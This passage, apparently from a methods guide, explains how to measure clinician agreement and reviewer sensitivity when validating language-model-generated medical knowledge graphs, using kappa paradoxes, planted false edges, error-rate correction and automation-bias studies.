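These are customary uses, not strict limits. Klein's software extends the coefficients in the table, apart from the ICC, to several reviewers and missing ratings. With three reviewers, it averages the agreement over all pairs. An edge rated 5, 5 and 4 has three pairs, one of which matches, so its raw agreement is one third. Most people use Fleiss's kappa for three or more reviewers. Despite its name, it isn't an extension of Cohen's kappa, because it pools the reviewers' habits.

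If only one of two reviewers rated an edge, that rating can't show agreement, but it still helps to estimate how that reviewer tends to rate. Klein cites evidence that using such ratings gives less biased results than dropping the edge, provided that ratings are missing completely at random. This is rarely true in a clinical review, because reviewers choose "cannot judge" for the difficult edges. No agreement coefficient can correct for that, so the builder should also publish the number of missing ratings.

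### Why kappa can be low when nearly every edge is correct

Kappa gives its strangest results when a graph contains few false edges, as a good graph does. Feinstein and Cicchetti (1990) described two paradoxes in *High agreement but low Kappa* and returned to them in a companion paper the same year. In one, reviewers agree on almost every case, but kappa is low because nearly all cases fall into one category. In the other, kappa is higher for reviewers who differ in how often they use each category than for reviewers who are alike in this, even though raw agreement is the same.

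Gwet illustrates the low values with two raters and 125 cases. The raters both answer yes for 118 cases, disagree on seven, and never both answer no, so their raw agreement is 94.4%. But raters who answer yes this often would match on about 94.5% of cases by chance, so Cohen's kappa is −0.02. AC1 for the same table is 0.94.

Gwet also derives how kappa depends on the mix of cases. His formula can be applied to two reviewers who each judge 95% of edges correctly, whether the edge is true or false, and who make their mistakes independently:

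| Share of edges that are correct | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90.5% | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 90% | 90.5% | 0.61 | 0.87 |
| 98% | 90.5% | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| 99% | 90.5% | 0.14 | 0.89 |

The reviewers are equally good in every row. Kappa falls because there are fewer and fewer false edges for them to agree on, while they still make occasional mistakes. *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen’s κ* reports that doctors and researchers have long been unhappy with kappa for this reason.

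AC1 isn't necessarily the right coefficient for an accurate graph, because it can be high even when reviewers don't read the edges. If two reviewers independently mark a random 95% of the edges correct without reading them, their raw agreement is also 90.5%. Their AC1 is 0.90, slightly higher than that of the careful reviewers in the last row, but their kappa is 0. If both approve every edge, AC1 is 1 and kappa is undefined because its formula divides zero by zero.

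Kappa's low value therefore partly reflects a real gap in the evidence. Gwet's two raters may well be reliable, but they never both answered no for the same case, so their ratings contain no evidence that they can recognize a negative one. AC1 is more stable because it is based on the assumption that lopsided ratings involve little guessing. When reviewers reject nothing, that assumption needs support from evidence other than their ratings.

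### The possible coefficients for MedCo

Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues reported no coefficient of agreement, but the recovered scores put raw agreement between 74% and 80%. Both clinicians rated 37 of the 50 edges 5, and ten edges got a 5 and a 4. The other three got either two 4s, which would count as agreement, or a 5 and a 3.

Kappa is highest if all three were pairs of 4s and the same clinician gave all ten of the other 4s:

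| | B gave 5 | B gave 4 | B gave 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A gave 5** | 37 | 10 | 0 | 47 |
| **A gave 4** | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| **A gave 3** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | 37 | 13 | 0 | 50 |

Chance agreement is (47 × 37 + 3 × 13) / 50² = 0.711, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.711) / (1 − 0.711), or about 0.31.

It is lowest if the three edges each got a 5 and a 3, and the clinicians shared the lower ratings about equally:

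| | B gave 5 | B gave 4 | B gave 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A gave 5** | 37 | 5 | 2 | 44 |
| **A gave 4** | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| **A gave 3** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | 43 | 5 | 2 | 50 |

Now chance agreement is (44 × 43 + 5 × 5 + 1 × 2) / 50² = 0.768. Kappa is (0.74 − 0.768) / (1 − 0.768), or about −0.12. It is negative because the clinicians never doubted the same edge.

The same two tables give very different values for the other coefficients:

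| Measure | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 74% | 80% |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.12 | 0.31 |
| Kappa with quadratic weights | −0.13 | 0.31 |
| Krippendorff's alpha (unordered) | −0.11 | 0.26 |
| ICC(2,1) | −0.13 | 0.31 |
| PABAK (five categories) | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| AC1 (five categories) | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| AC2 with quadratic weights | 0.96 | 0.98 |

These are bounds calculated from the published means and standard deviations, not results that MedCo's researchers reported. The true values lie somewhere between them.

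Kappa stays low even with partial credit for near matches. Quadratic weights treat a 5 and a 4 as nearly a match, but this raises the agreement expected by chance as well as the observed agreement. The ICC is low for a related reason. The edges' scores vary so little that even small differences between the clinicians make up much of the total variance.

The other paradox also appears here. With raw agreement at 80%, kappa is 0.31 if one clinician gave all ten of the 4s in the mixed pairs, but only 0.26 if each gave five of them. Kappa is therefore higher when one reviewer is stricter, though few builders would consider that pair more reliable.

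Oddly, AC1 depends on how many ratings the scale offers, even if nobody uses the lower ones. The table with the highest kappa contains only 4s and 5s. If the scale had offered only those two ratings, the same 50 pairs would have given an AC1 of 0.73 instead of 0.79.

Merging ratings can change the results even more. Suppose the builder counts 4 and 5 as "correct" and everything else as "not correct". In the table with the highest kappa, the clinicians then agree on all 50 edges, and kappa can't be calculated. In the other table they agree on 47, with a kappa of −0.03 and an AC1 of 0.94. So the builder should choose both the categories and the coefficient before seeing the ratings.

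None of these values suggests that MedCo's clinicians reviewed poorly. Most of their disagreements were between the close ratings "correct" and "somewhat correct". Xie and colleagues' two experts also had a low kappa in their first round, but they agreed on only 55% of the edges.

### Two studies of clinicians disagreeing

Oren, Hertz-Palmor and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations*, measured agreement on directed links in short case descriptions rather than in a graph of medical codes. Language models wrote the descriptions, which were about fictional patients with post-traumatic stress disorder. A psychological theory of the disorder describes five components that can influence one another, including triggers, traumatic memory and a sense of current threat. Two clinical raters read 150 of the descriptions and judged whether each one expressed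 each of the 20 possible directed links between components. They made 3,000 judgements each, without knowing how the model had been instructed.

The raters' AC1 was 0.63 on the yes-or-no questions, and the ICC was 0.67 for their scores, from 0 to 1, of how prominent each link was. The AC1 implies a raw agreement of between about 72% and 82%, depending on how often the raters answered yes, so they disagreed on roughly 550 to 840 of the 3,000 questions. They had a text to check, so a builder whose reviewers have none shouldn't be surprised by a similar level of disagreement.

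In *Evaluating large language model workflows in clinical decision support* (2025), Gaber, Shaik and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a long-superseded Anthropic model, name the medical specialty responsible for each diagnosis in emergency department records. Four clinicians from different institutions then rated samples of these assignments as correct, partially correct, reasonable but suboptimal, or incorrect. Clinicians 1 and 2 rated the same 200 cases, and Clinicians 3 and 4 rated another 200.

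| Clinician | Cases | Rated correct | Rated incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 200 | 93.77% | 0% |
| 2 | First 200 | 82.05% | 9.15% |
| 3 | Other 200 | 81.91% | 1.02% |
| 4 | Other 200 | 68.94% | 1.02% |

Gaber and colleagues report that Clinician 2 marked 9.15% of assignments incorrect, compared with an average of 0.68% for the other three clinicians, and say that Clinician 2 rated more stringently. The comparison with Clinician 1 is more informative because those two reviewed the same assignments. Clinician 1 marked none of them incorrect, so the two disagreed about every assignment that Clinician 2 rejected. If only one of them had reviewed these assignments, the researchers would have reported an error rate of either zero or 9%.

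The two clinicians had a raw agreement of 90.85% on whether an assignment was incorrect. Their kappa was 0 because Clinician 1 gave the same answer every time, while their AC1 was 0.90. If a builder published only the AC1, agreement would look excellent, even though the clinicians never agreed that any particular assignment was incorrect.

Clinicians 3 and 4 had identical error rates, but they could have rejected entirely different assignments. They also differed by 13 percentage points in how often they chose "correct", so they must have rated at least 13% of the assignments differently. Measuring their agreement requires comparing their ratings edge by edge.

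### From agreement to truth

Even perfect agreement doesn't show that the reviewers are right, because they may all have made the same mistake. Two doctors who both think of bisoprolol may approve the edge for the whole class of selective beta blockers, and two who haven't seen the definition of `complicates` may approve a reversed edge.

Shared mistakes can raise agreement. Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of the false edges. If their misses are independent, they both miss only 1% of the false edges and agree on 82%. If they learned the same incorrect rule and miss the same edges, they both miss 10% and agree on every false edge. Together, the second pair finds fewer errors, but it would score higher on every agreement coefficient that can be calculated.

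*A Reappraisal of the Kappa Coefficient* concludes that kappa can indicate validity under certain circumstances, but warns that the errors in paired measurements may not be independent. Gwet's argument for AC1 depends on a similar assumption, that any rating that isn't a guess is correct. That assumption fails when a clinician confidently believes something false. Clinicians are more likely to share such beliefs if they trained in the same place, work in the same specialty or read the same rationale from the model. Choosing reviewers with different backgrounds may therefore lower their agreement but improve the review.

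Oren and colleagues found a gap between agreement and correctness in another part of their study. Two doctors judged whether each story showed a sense of current threat. For stories that the models had written only from details such as the patient's age and occupation, the doctors' AC1 with each other was 0.67, but their AC1 with the list of components the researchers had specified for each patient was about −0.5. The models never received that list, so the doctors may have read the stories correctly and agreed on what they contained, even though the stories didn't match the list. Similarly, two clinicians might agree that a rationale supports an edge's label even if the medical claim is false.

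Disagreement doesn't show that an edge is false. It may come from a careless rating, an unclear definition or a claim that is true for only some patients. The last kind of disagreement is useful to the graph's builder. If one clinician gives an edge a 5 on MedCo's scale and the other a 3, the second may have thought of a condition that the first took for granted. Adding that condition to the edge would improve the graph more than averaging the ratings to 4.

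The three MedCo edges that scored 4 and the three `causes_adverse_event` edges that scored 4.5 would be good places to look for this. The researchers have the original ratings and could check in a few minutes.

### What to report

The full table of paired ratings, with one reviewer's ratings in the rows and the other's in the columns, is the most useful thing to publish. For MedCo, it would have only three rows and three columns and take less space than the table of means in the appendix. Readers could use it to calculate any agreement coefficient and see whether the reviewers ever doubted the same edge. Separate tables for the dangerous relation types would show whether agreement on harmless labels hides disagreement about contraindications. With three or more reviewers, a list of edges with everyone's ratings would give readers the same information.

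Raw agreement comes next, followed by a coefficient that suits the rating scale, reported with its weights and the number of categories. When nearly all ratings are favourable, it makes sense to report both kappa and AC1 or AC2, since a large gap between them indicates that the sample contained few edges that the reviewers could agree to reject. The number of edges that both reviewers rejected explains this gap better than either coefficient. All these figures should be calculated from ratings made before any discussion, because later agreement partly reflects reviewers persuading each other.

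Each coefficient also needs a confidence interval. With the variance formula that Klein describes, the highest kappa among the MedCo tables is 0.31, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 0.59. The AC1 for the same table is 0.79, with an interval from 0.66 to 0.91. The interval for kappa is so wide because kappa depends heavily on the three edges that both clinicians would have rated 4. Both intervals are only a rough guide because they treat the 50 edges as a simple random sample, which they weren't.

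They also apply only to these two clinicians. Klein explains that it takes at least three reviewers to estimate how much a coefficient would vary with other reviewers. In Gaber and colleagues' study, the error rate differed by nine percentage points depending on the clinician, so in a small review this unmeasured variation between reviewers may account for most of the uncertainty.

Researchers often describe agreement coefficients in words, using a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. On this scale, values below zero are "poor", 0.61 to 0.80 are "substantial" and anything above 0.80 is "almost perfect". Agreement in the MedCo table with the lowest kappa is poor by kappa, substantial by AC1 and almost perfect by AC2. Because the label depends on the coefficient, it is better for builders to publish the table and leave the labels out.

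## Testing whether reviewers would catch a false link

Ratings alone can't show whether reviewers would notice a false edge, because nobody knows which of the rated edges are false. If reviewers approve all 50 edges in a sample, the edges may all be correct, or some may be false but sound right to a clinician.

The problem affects any error count that depends on what reviewers notice. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of a model's responses. If they noticed only 60% of the affected responses and raised no false alarms, the true share would be 10.8%.

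### Sixty graphs and two opposite rankings

A study of inferred links shows how hard a favourable review can be to interpret. In *MedG–KRP*, Rosenbaum, Jiang and colleagues (2024) had three language models draw graphs of causes and effects around 20 diseases. The models were GPT-4, Llama3-70b and PalmyraMed-70b, a version of Llama with extra medical training, and all three are long outdated. The researchers prompted each model for up to three direct causes and three direct effects of each disease, then did the same for the concepts the model named. Finally, they asked the model whether each concept directly causes each of the others.

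Three medical students scored each of the 60 graphs for accuracy, from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 4 (completely accurate), and for comprehensiveness on a similar scale. The researchers also compared the edges with BIOS, a large biomedical knowledge graph. They counted an edge as a hit if BIOS connected its two concepts through at most five others. Precision is the share of a model's edges that were hits, and recall is the number of hits relative to the number of relevant edges in BIOS.

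| Model | Accuracy | Comprehensiveness | BIOS precision | BIOS recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.37 | 3.23 | 16.3% | 1.1% |
| Llama3-70b | 3.28 | 3.00 | 20.1% | 1.2% |
| PalmyraMed-70b | 3.13 | 2.97 | 24.3% | 3.3% |

The students ranked GPT-4 first and PalmyraMed last, and the comparison with BIOS reversed the order.

The students may have been wrong. Rosenbaum and colleagues call the review subjective and report that opinions often varied widely. The three students gave PalmyraMed's graph for achalasia, a swallowing disorder, accuracy scores of 4, 1 and 3. Each score also covered a whole graph, with 79 edges on average, so a student could miss several false edges and still give a reasonable-looking score. GPT-4's lead may also be due to chance. In the published scores, it beat PalmyraMed on accuracy for 12 diseases and did worse for seven. The average difference was 0.23 points,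 with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.52.

BIOS may also have been a poor standard. It is probably incomplete, and the researchers expect precision would have been higher if an expert had judged every edge. Gaps alone would lower all three scores without necessarily changing their order, but the researchers suspect PalmyraMed's training sources resembled those of BIOS. If so, its concepts would have matched BIOS more often, which would have favored it because an edge with an unmatched concept counted as a miss. PalmyraMed's lead in recall comes mostly from one disease, heart attack, where its recall was 39.3%. Without that disease, its recall falls to about 1.5%, compared with 1.1% for GPT-4.

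The comparison with BIOS also ignored direction and accepted almost any type of relation. The students complained that PalmyraMed often presented risk factors as causes, an error this comparison could hardly detect. They also noticed that it had named some medical concepts after itself. The students caught some errors, but the study can't show how many they missed. The researchers could have measured this by adding known errors to some of the graphs.

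### Planting false edges

To test reviewers, the builder mixes planted false edges into the sample and counts how many they reject. The planted edges should resemble errors that a language model might make:

| Method | Planted false edge | Why it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse the direction | Cirrhosis → `complicates` → oesophageal varices | The swollen veins are a complication of cirrhosis, not its source. |
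| Swap the relation type | Amiodarone → `treats` → hypothyroidism | The drug can cause an underactive thyroid, so the label should be `causes_adverse_event`. |
| Use a near-miss indication | Mesalazine → `treats` → irritable bowel syndrome | The drug is an established treatment for ulcerative colitis, a different bowel disease. |

Someone who won't rate the sample should check every planted edge against a named reference. Swapping drugs at random can produce a true claim, since doctors use many drugs for more than one condition. An edge that is merely unsupported is also unsuitable unless the rating guide requires reviewers to reject such edges.

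The planted edges should be about as hard to judge as the real ones. The builder can match them by relation type, how common the codes are and medical specialty. If reviewers see rationales, each planted edge needs one too, written by the same model and of the same length. The original edge shouldn't appear in the same sample, because a reviewer who sees both directions of `complicates` will know that one is probably wrong.

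Reviewers can know that the sample contains planted edges, but not which ones or how many. Knowing about the planted edges may make them more careful than usual, which is acceptable if they rate the planted and real edges in the same session, since the extra care applies to both. The measured sensitivity wouldn't apply to a later review without planted edges.

Reviewers sometimes reject correct edges, so the builder also needs edges known to be correct, matched in the same way. A sample might contain 500 randomly chosen edges from the graph, 50 planted false ones and 100 known correct ones, in random order. At two minutes an edge, the 150 test edges would add five hours of work for each reviewer.

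The builder should keep the planted edges in a separate file, never load them into the graph, and exclude them from the graph's error rate. Before release, the builder should search the graph for every planted claim, because a false edge left in by mistake would carry a clinician's approval if a reviewer had accepted it.

### Correcting the error rate

The test measures reviewers' sensitivity (Se), the share of false edges they flag as false, and their specificity (Sp), the share of correct edges they accept. If reviewers flag 30 of 50 planted false edges and accept 98 of 100 known correct ones, their sensitivity is 60% and their specificity is 98%.

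Let p be the true share of false edges in the graph and q the share that reviewers flag in a random sample. The flags include the false edges they catch and the correct edges they wrongly reject:

q = p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp)

Solving for p gives

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) attributes this correction to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen and applies it to language models that judge answers. The algebra is the same for clinicians. The test set can contain a far larger share of false edges than the graph does, because the builder calculates sensitivity from the false edges alone and specificity from the correct ones alone.

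Suppose the reviewers flag 20 of the 500 randomly chosen edges, so q is 4%. The corrected rate is (0.04 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.02 / 0.58, or about 3.4%. This is lower than the raw 4% even though the reviewers miss two in five false edges. At an error rate of 3.4%, the sample would contain about 17 false edges, and the reviewers would catch about 10 of them. The other 10 flags would be false alarms among the 483 correct edges.

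In a second invented case, reviewers flag none of 50 randomly chosen edges. Their sensitivity is again 60%, but their specificity is 100%. The formula therefore estimates an error rate of zero, which is too optimistic. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports a similar failure with a model judge that checked automated transactions. The judge flagged nothing in one batch, so the corrected estimate was zero defects, although human reviewers had confirmed 23.

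An upper limit is more useful here. The chance that reviewers flag a randomly chosen edge is p × Se, so the chance of no flags in n edges is (1 − p × Se)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

p = [1 − 0.05^(1/n)] / Se

If reviewers catch every false edge and flag none of 50, the upper limit on the share of false edges is 5.8%. If they catch only 60% of false edges, the limit rises to 5.8% / 0.60, or 9.7%. For a MedCo relation type with only five randomly chosen edges, none of them flagged, the limit would rise from 45% to 75%.

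If two clinicians rate each edge, the builder needs to know the pair's sensitivity under the rule used to combine their ratings. Suppose an edge is flagged if either clinician rejects it. If each clinician independently catches 60% of false edges, the pair would catch 84%, but the false alarm rate would rise from 2% to about 4%. Clinicians often miss the same false edges, so the builder should count how many planted edges the pair caught instead of multiplying the individual rates.

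### How much a small test leaves open

The corrected 3.4% depends on two rates that are themselves estimates:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected error rate when q is 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 4.2% |
| 60% | 98% | 3.4% |
| 70% | 98% | 2.9% |
| 60% | 96% | 0% |
| 60% | 99% | 5.1% |
| 60% | 100% | 6.7% |

Specificity matters more than sensitivity in this example because nearly all the edges are correct, so even with a small false-alarm rate, many of the flags are false alarms. If q is lower than the false-alarm rate, the formula gives a negative number. This happened in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), where a model judge checked whether recommended items existed in a catalogue. For one set of films, specificity was estimated from only three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

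If reviewers flag false and correct edges equally often, the denominator, Se + Sp − 1, is zero and no correction is possible. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that when the denominator is small, the corrected estimate becomes unstable and its interval can widen sharply.

Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that includes all three sources of uncertainty. Apart from small adjustments to the counts, its standard error is

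√[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + p² Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)

where m₀ is the number of known correct edges and m₁ the number of planted false ones. If sensitivity and specificity were known exactly, the Wilson interval for 20 flags in 500 edges would translate into an error rate of 1.0% to 7.1%. With 100 known correct edges and 50 planted false ones, Lee and colleagues' full formula gives 0% to 8.9%. More than two thirds of the variance comes from the uncertainty about specificity.

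A specialist can remove most of that uncertainty by looking up the 20 flagged edges and discarding the false alarms. If 10 flags remain, q becomes 2%, specificity is effectively 100%, and the corrected rate is 2% / 0.60, or 3.3%. The interval narrows to about 1.7–6.5%. The builder no longer needs the 100 known correct edges, provided that the specialist doesn't dismiss real errors.

A sample without flags has no false alarms to discard, so the remaining uncertainty is about sensitivity. One cautious method divides the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval for q by the lower end of one for sensitivity. For 50 edges without a flag, it gives these limits:

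| Planted edges caught | 95% interval for sensitivity | Upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 12 of 20 | 36% to 81% | 19.7% |
| 30 of 50 | 45% to 74% | 15.7% |
| 60 of 100 | 50% to 70% | 14.3% |

All three are well above 9.7%, partly because the method is deliberately cautious. Going from 20 planted edges to 50 helps more than going from 50 to 100. After that, the builder would do better to review more edges from the graph.

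These intervals don't account for the possibility that planted errors differ from real ones. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) corrects a classifier's results in the same way and notes that the method assumes constant sensitivity and specificity across all items. The paper builds its interval from 10,000 simulated values of both rates, but the result still depends on that assumption.

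Planted errors may be easier to catch than a model's own. Swapping labels mechanically will produce some absurd claims, while a model's errors tend to sound plausible and have already passed the clean-up step. The test would then overestimate reviewers' sensitivity, and the corrected error rate would be too low. Planted errors can also be too hard to catch, particularly if a specialist picks subtle ones while the model's real mistakes are as blatant as recommending anticoagulants for haemorrhage.

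The mix of errors also matters. Suppose reviewers catch nine of ten swapped labels but only three of ten reversed directions. Their overall sensitivity is 60%, which gives an upper limit of 9.7% for 50 edges without a flag. If the graph's real errors are mostly reversals, the relevant sensitivity is 30% and the limit is 19.4%. If they are mostly swapped labels, the relevant sensitivity is 90% and the limit is 6.5%. The builder should therefore report sensitivity for each kind of planted error.

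The best check uses real errors. If specialists later verify every contraindication in the graph against references, the builder can count how many of the false ones passed the ordinary review. There may be only a few, but the builder doesn't have to guess what a realistic error looks like.

### What wrong advice does to clinicians

Experiments on diagnosis give some idea of how often clinicians accept a model's errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomized trial from the summer of 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate a model's output. Half could consult unaltered recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and the other half could consult recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases. About 70% of participants consulted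 the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Physicians given sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). If both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the raw gap on the flawed cases was about 23 points. The trial had no group without advice, so part of the gap may come from lacking sound advice rather than believing flawed advice.

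Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They randomized 72 AI-trained physicians, who again worked on six cases with deliberate errors in three, this time with ChatGPT-5.1. One group also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic-light warning based on three other models' ratings. This group scored 7.6 points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). A similar warning could help clinicians correct a graph, but the clinicians' ratings would then partly reflect the other models' ratings.

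An older experiment suggests that errors are harder to catch when the system making them has a good record. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the share fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. A reviewer who has just approved 40 correct links may likewise miss a false one.

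The effect isn't always so large. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate. Wrong advice overturned an initially correct answer about 7% of the time. Still, the AI estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own first estimate did, and the AI estimate's influence grew under time pressure.

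None of these experiments asked clinicians to rate edges, so their percentages shouldn't be used to estimate reviewer sensitivity. The physicians were trying to solve a case and could use the model for help, whereas a reviewer's task is to look for mistakes, so reviewers may be more suspicious. But the physicians could check the advice against a patient's details or an image, which reviewers of inferred edges don't have. The experiments also contained far more errors than a good graph would. Still, they show that clinicians can accept plausible errors despite medical training and even training in AI.

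### When to show the rationale

The builder also has to decide whether reviewers should see the model's rationale, which could remind them of a mechanism they had forgotten or make a false edge sound reasonable.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, ran the experiment closest to this decision. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 questions alone. For each question, they then saw a model's answer with its citations, judged whether the citations supported it, and could change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 correct ones.

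Physicians did much worse when the model's wrong answer seemed to have evidence behind it. Those whose first answer was correct kept it in 23 of 25 cases when they thought no citation supported the model's answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers didn't randomize the apparent support, so some physicians may have judged a citation supportive because the answer had already persuaded them. Still, a rationale for a false edge would look like evidence in much the same way as a citation does.

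Studies that varied the explanation have had mixed results. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, even with visual explanations. Accuracy fell by 11.3 points with the biased advice alone (*Local Deployment of Open-Weight Language Models in Dermatology*) and by 9.1 points with explanations (*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, 2026). That study used images rather than fluent text to explain the advice. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) tested text and found that persuasive explanations increased people's reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones, without improving their accuracy.

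*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found the opposite for questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. People recovered from 47.5% of the model's wrong answers when they saw its explanation, compared with 27.5% when they saw only the answer. This is probably because an LSAT question contains everything needed to check the reasoning, so a bad explanation can reveal that the answer is wrong. A rationale for an inferred edge usually relies on medical facts that don't appear on the page, so a reviewer who doesn't know those facts has little to check it against.

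There are three ways to present the rationale:

| Display | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden throughout | The rating reflects the reviewer's own knowledge and research. | Reviewers may reject unfamiliar but correct edges, or answer "cannot judge" more often. |
| Shown after a first rating | The builder can see which ratings the rationale changed. | Each edge takes longer. |
| Shown throughout | The review is quicker and tests the edge as users will see it, if they will see rationales too. | A persuasive error may influence every rating. |

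To estimate an error rate, the builder should hide the rationale at least until reviewers have submitted a first rating that they can't change. If time allows, reviewers can then read the rationale and rate the edge again, naming an independent source for any change. The builder calculates the error rate from the first ratings and uses the second ones to find edges that need correction. Reviewers should rate the planted edges in the same way, and the builder should calculate sensitivity from the first ratings too. A drop in sensitivity after reviewers read the rationales would show that the rationales were misleading them.

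Showing the rationale throughout makes sense if doctors will see it beside each edge and the builder wants to know whether the two together would mislead them. The result then measures the reviewers' response to both. The planted edges are essential here, since reviewers may approve an edge only because the model argues well for it.

Hiding the rationale doesn't make the review fully independent, because reviewers still see the edge's label, which is the model's answer. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* showed human labellers the model judge's verdict and acknowledges that this pulled their labels towards it. For a small part of the sample, the builder could therefore show only the two codes and ask reviewers to choose the relation from the list of permitted labels. A clinician who sees "amiodarone" and "hypothyroidism" without a label has to recall how they are related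 and can't simply accept the model's choice. This takes more effort than approving a sentence, and some pairs have several correct labels.

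## Checking links against records, databases, literature and other models

A clinician's rating records that clinician's opinion of an edge. Builders can also check edges against code tables, patient records, drug labels, guidelines, research papers and other language models. Most of these checks test something narrower than whether the edge is true.

Suppose a model has proposed this edge from its general knowledge:

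amitriptyline (N06AA09) → `treats` → type 2 diabetes with diabetic polyneuropathy (E11.42)

Amitriptyline is an old antidepressant. Doctors also prescribe it in low doses for nerve pain, including the pain that diabetes can cause in the feet.

| Check | Likely result | What the result establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Code tables | Both codes exist and have the expected names. | The edge refers to real concepts. |
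| Patient records | The two codes appear together more often than chance predicts. | The codes are associated. |
| Drug labels | The US label lists only depression, while the British one also lists nerve pain. | One of the two regulators has approved the use. |
| Guidelines | Diabetes guidelines include the drug among the options for painful neuropathy. | Specialists accept the use for patients with pain. |
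| Research papers | Trials, most of them small, report pain relief. | Evidence exists, and a reader can judge its strength. |
| Other models | They accept the edge. | The models concur. |
| Clinicians | They rate it correct. | Clinicians think it is correct. |

The guidelines also show that the edge is too broad. E11.42 includes patients whose neuropathy causes numbness but no pain, and amitriptyline doesn't repair their nerves. A strict reviewer would therefore add "with pain" as a condition.

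### Correct, supported or both

A doctor may approve the amitriptyline edge from experience without having read any of the trials. A librarian with no opinion on the matter could find the British label in a minute. The doctor's answer concerns correctness and the librarian's concerns support, so the builder should store them in separate fields. All four combinations can occur:

| | A source states the claim | Nobody has found an adequate source |
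|---|---|---|
| **Clinicians think it correct** | Amitriptyline treats painful diabetic neuropathy. | Atenolol treats heart failure. |
| **Clinicians think it incorrect** | Digoxin treats digitalis poisoning. | Anticoagulants treat haemorrhage. |

Clinicians might approve the atenolol edge because they are thinking of bisoprolol, a related drug with good evidence. Moodley and colleagues found a source for the digoxin edge in a drug database, but the database entry was wrong. The support field should therefore contain more than a "yes". It should give the source's name and date and the sentence that makes the claim, so that somebody else can judge whether the source is adequate.

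MedCo's review tells readers which row its 50 edges belong in, but not which column.

### Codes that exist and codes that fit

*Synthetic Hospital* describes an unusually detailed code check. A language model, Kimi 2.5, read medical exam questions and suggested an ICD-10-CM code for each diagnosis it found. Software then checked the suggestions against the official table for 2025. It tried the following steps in order:

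| Step | Share of 53,746 diagnosis mentions |
|---|---|
| Accept the model's code if it is in the table and specific enough for billing | 83.2% |
| Otherwise, find an official description identical to the diagnosis name | 0.2% |
| Otherwise, accept the most similar description if its similarity score is at least 0.70 | 4.3% |
| Otherwise, keep the model's code but flag it as unvalidated | 7.3% |
| If there is no code to keep, leave the diagnosis uncoded | 5.0% |

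After the software merged repeated mentions, the graph had 9,623 diagnoses. Of these, 75.9% had a validated code and 14.6%, or about 1,400, had a flagged code that only the model had proposed. The flagged share is twice as high among diagnoses as among mentions because validated diagnoses were mentioned about 6.5 times each, compared with 2.8 for flagged ones. The model's codes were apparently less reliable for rarer diagnoses.

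A flagged code may be real. About 23,000 of the table's 97,584 codes are headings too general for billing, and the first step rejects those too. The flag means nobody has confirmed the code, so an edge attached to it may point to the wrong concept or to none.

Validation can miss a wrong code because the first step doesn't compare the code's official name with the diagnosis. In the paper's worked example, a man's perforated appendicitis has the code K35.890. That code exists, but in ICD-10-CM it means acute appendicitis without perforation or gangrene. Lehmann and colleagues call this kind of error misuse. It has little effect in the benchmark, which scores diagnoses only by the first three characters (K35, acute appendicitis). But in a graph that links diagnoses to operations or antibiotics, it could link one kind of appendicitis to the treatment for the other.

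Clinicians who see only the diagnosis name are unlikely to notice that it doesn't match the code. They would correctly approve an edge about perforated appendicitis, and software would then apply it to patients coded K35.890. Reviewers should therefore see the official name of each code instead of the model's wording.

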